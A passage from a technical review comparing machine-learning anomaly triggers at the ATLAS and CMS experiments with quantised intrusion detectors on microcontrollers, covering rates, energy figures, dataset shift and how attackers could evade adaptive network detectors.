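ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the same collider, started taking data with its anomaly trigger, GELATO, in May 2025. GELATO has a network at each stage of the trigger. The Level 1 network is a variational autoencoder trained together with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish reconstructed events from real ones. Addepalli (2025) describes the Level 1 network's quantisation-aware training, which used the same numerical precision as Level 1 objects. Only the encoder runs on the FPGA, and the events it selects go to a simpler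 autoencoder on ordinary processors.

Both networks were trained on 2024 data recorded in conditions close to those of 2025. ATLAS introduced the trigger slowly, and Jia (2025) reported in September 2025 that it was running but still building up to full capacity. Giacalone gives rates of 1 event a second at Level 1 and 0.1 a second after the second stage, against targets of 500 and 10. Those figures appear to be out of date, since Addepalli (2026) reported in a June talk that GELATO has run at its target rates during 2026, with 360 events a second in its main physics stream.

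### The events that nobody kept

Continuous operation is strong evidence that a circuit meets its deadlines, since missing them would disrupt data-taking. It also shows whether rates stay within their limits and whether the hardware keeps working for months. How well a trigger detects anomalies is harder to judge, because most of the anomalies it misses are in the events it discards.

CMS records a small random sample of events regardless of their scores. In the run that Emami and colleagues used, this sample contained about 34 events a second out of 40 million, or one in 1.2 million. A new kind of event that occurred 100,000 times during the run would have had about an 8% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and physicists would still have had to recognise it.

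Detection estimates therefore still rely on simulated signals and have the same limits as the tests on simulated collisions. For instance, Gandrakota estimates that AXOL1TL at 1,000 events a second gives a 46% gain in efficiency over the rest of Level 1 for one hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson.

Live running doesn't show how much detection performance was lost to compression either, because the trigger runs only the compressed networks. Rescoring the random sample with full-precision versions would show how quantisation changes the scores of normal events, but the sample contains too few anomalies to show how many the compressed ones miss.

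### Intrusion detectors on microcontrollers

Running an intrusion detector on a cheap chip inside a sensor or router avoids sending network traffic elsewhere for analysis. In *Sub-Millijoule Intrusion Detection on a Commodity MCU Neural Processing Unit*, Tsai (2026) tested small INT8 networks (103,000 to 119,000 parameters) on an STM32N6, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator. The tests ran on real boards through the manufacturer's remote testing service.

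In *Lightweight Machine Learning Intrusion Detection for IoT/IIoT Networks* (2026), De Bernardis, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested simpler models on an Arduino Mega 2560, which has 8 KB of working memory, and an ESP32-C3, which has 400 KB. The table also includes a detector from *Intrusion Detection on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices with Hardware-Aware ML and DL* by Diab, Chehade and colleagues (2025), using the figures Tsai cites.

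| Detector | Hardware | Delay | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 network (Tsai) | STM32N6 with accelerator | 0.29–0.46 ms | 44–69 µJ, estimated |
| Decision tree (De Bernardis and colleagues) | ESP32-C3 | 5.6 µs | not given |
| Hardware-aware model (Diab and colleagues) | Raspberry Pi 3B+ | 27 ms | about 6.75 mJ, estimated |

Tsai measured the delays but calculated the energy figures by multiplying those delays by 150 milliwatts, a value from the manufacturer's reference workload. The accelerator's reported speed advantage of 2.7 to 4.2 times reflects both the hardware and the number format, because the slower version ran on the ordinary processor with 32-bit numbers. None of the STM32N6 delays include the time needed to capture packets and compute the classifier's input features, so a complete detector would take longer.

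The bench trials used few inputs to check whether models agreed. Tsai compared FP32 and INT8 predictions on 1,000 examples from NSL-KDD, an old but popular network traffic dataset, and the predictions matched on 99% of them. De Bernardis and colleagues timed each model 250 times on each of two inputs. The repetition makes the measured delay reliable, but the trial shows agreement between the chip and the original model on only those two inputs.

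Agreement with the original also has limited value if the original misses attacks. On NSL-KDD, Tsai's networks labelled 63% of one category of attack as normal traffic. In these attacks, which make up 0.8% of the training data and 12.2% of the test data, an outsider gains access to a machine. The shortage of training examples is a much more likely main cause than quantisation, given the 99% agreement with the original.

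NSL-KDD derives from traffic generated in 1998, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of performance on a modern network. De Bernardis and colleagues addressed this problem more directly by comparing the features of their training dataset, TON_IoT, with those of CIC-IoT-Dataset2023. They found large shifts, the largest in packet asymmetry, a measure of how unevenly packets flow in the two directions.

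Shifts of this kind can lower any classifier's accuracy, and they can also cause clipping in a quantised one. Tsai, for example, set the integer ranges from the minimum and maximum of 1,000 samples, so the device would clip any larger values on a new network. The shifts De Bernardis and colleagues report are differences between inputs, so they don't by themselves show how many attacks a detector would miss on a new network.

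### From collisions to attackers

Pileup at CMS changes for known physical reasons, and CMS can measure it separately from the anomaly score. The proton collisions also don't adapt to the trigger. An attacker, however, may study an intrusion detector and choose traffic that scores low, and a steady alarm rate would not reveal this. Adversarial tests of quantised intrusion detectors cover only the attacks that researchers tried.

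An attacker could exploit automatic threshold control by flooding the network with strange but harmless traffic. The controller will raise the threshold, and a real attack with a moderately high score may then pass unnoticed. Retraining carries a similar risk because it relies on anomalies being rare in recent data, and an attacker who controls enough devices can make malicious traffic common.

False alarms are also a bigger problem in security. If AXOL1TL selects 1,000 events a second, it passes one event in 40,000. Nearly all the selected events can be ordinary, because later software and statistical analysis will sort them. A network monitor that flagged the same fraction of 1,000 connections a second would raise about 2,160 alarms a day for people to investigate. Missed detections matter more in security too, because a single missed intrusion can be enough to compromise a company, while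 physicists draw conclusions from large samples of events.

CMS's engineering methods are easier to transfer than its results. A company can run a new detector on live traffic with its alarms disconnected, as CMS did with the test crate, and compare the chip's scores with those from a software emulation. It can also store a random sample of all traffic and have analysts label it. But if one connection in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 connections has about a 90% chance of containing no attacks.
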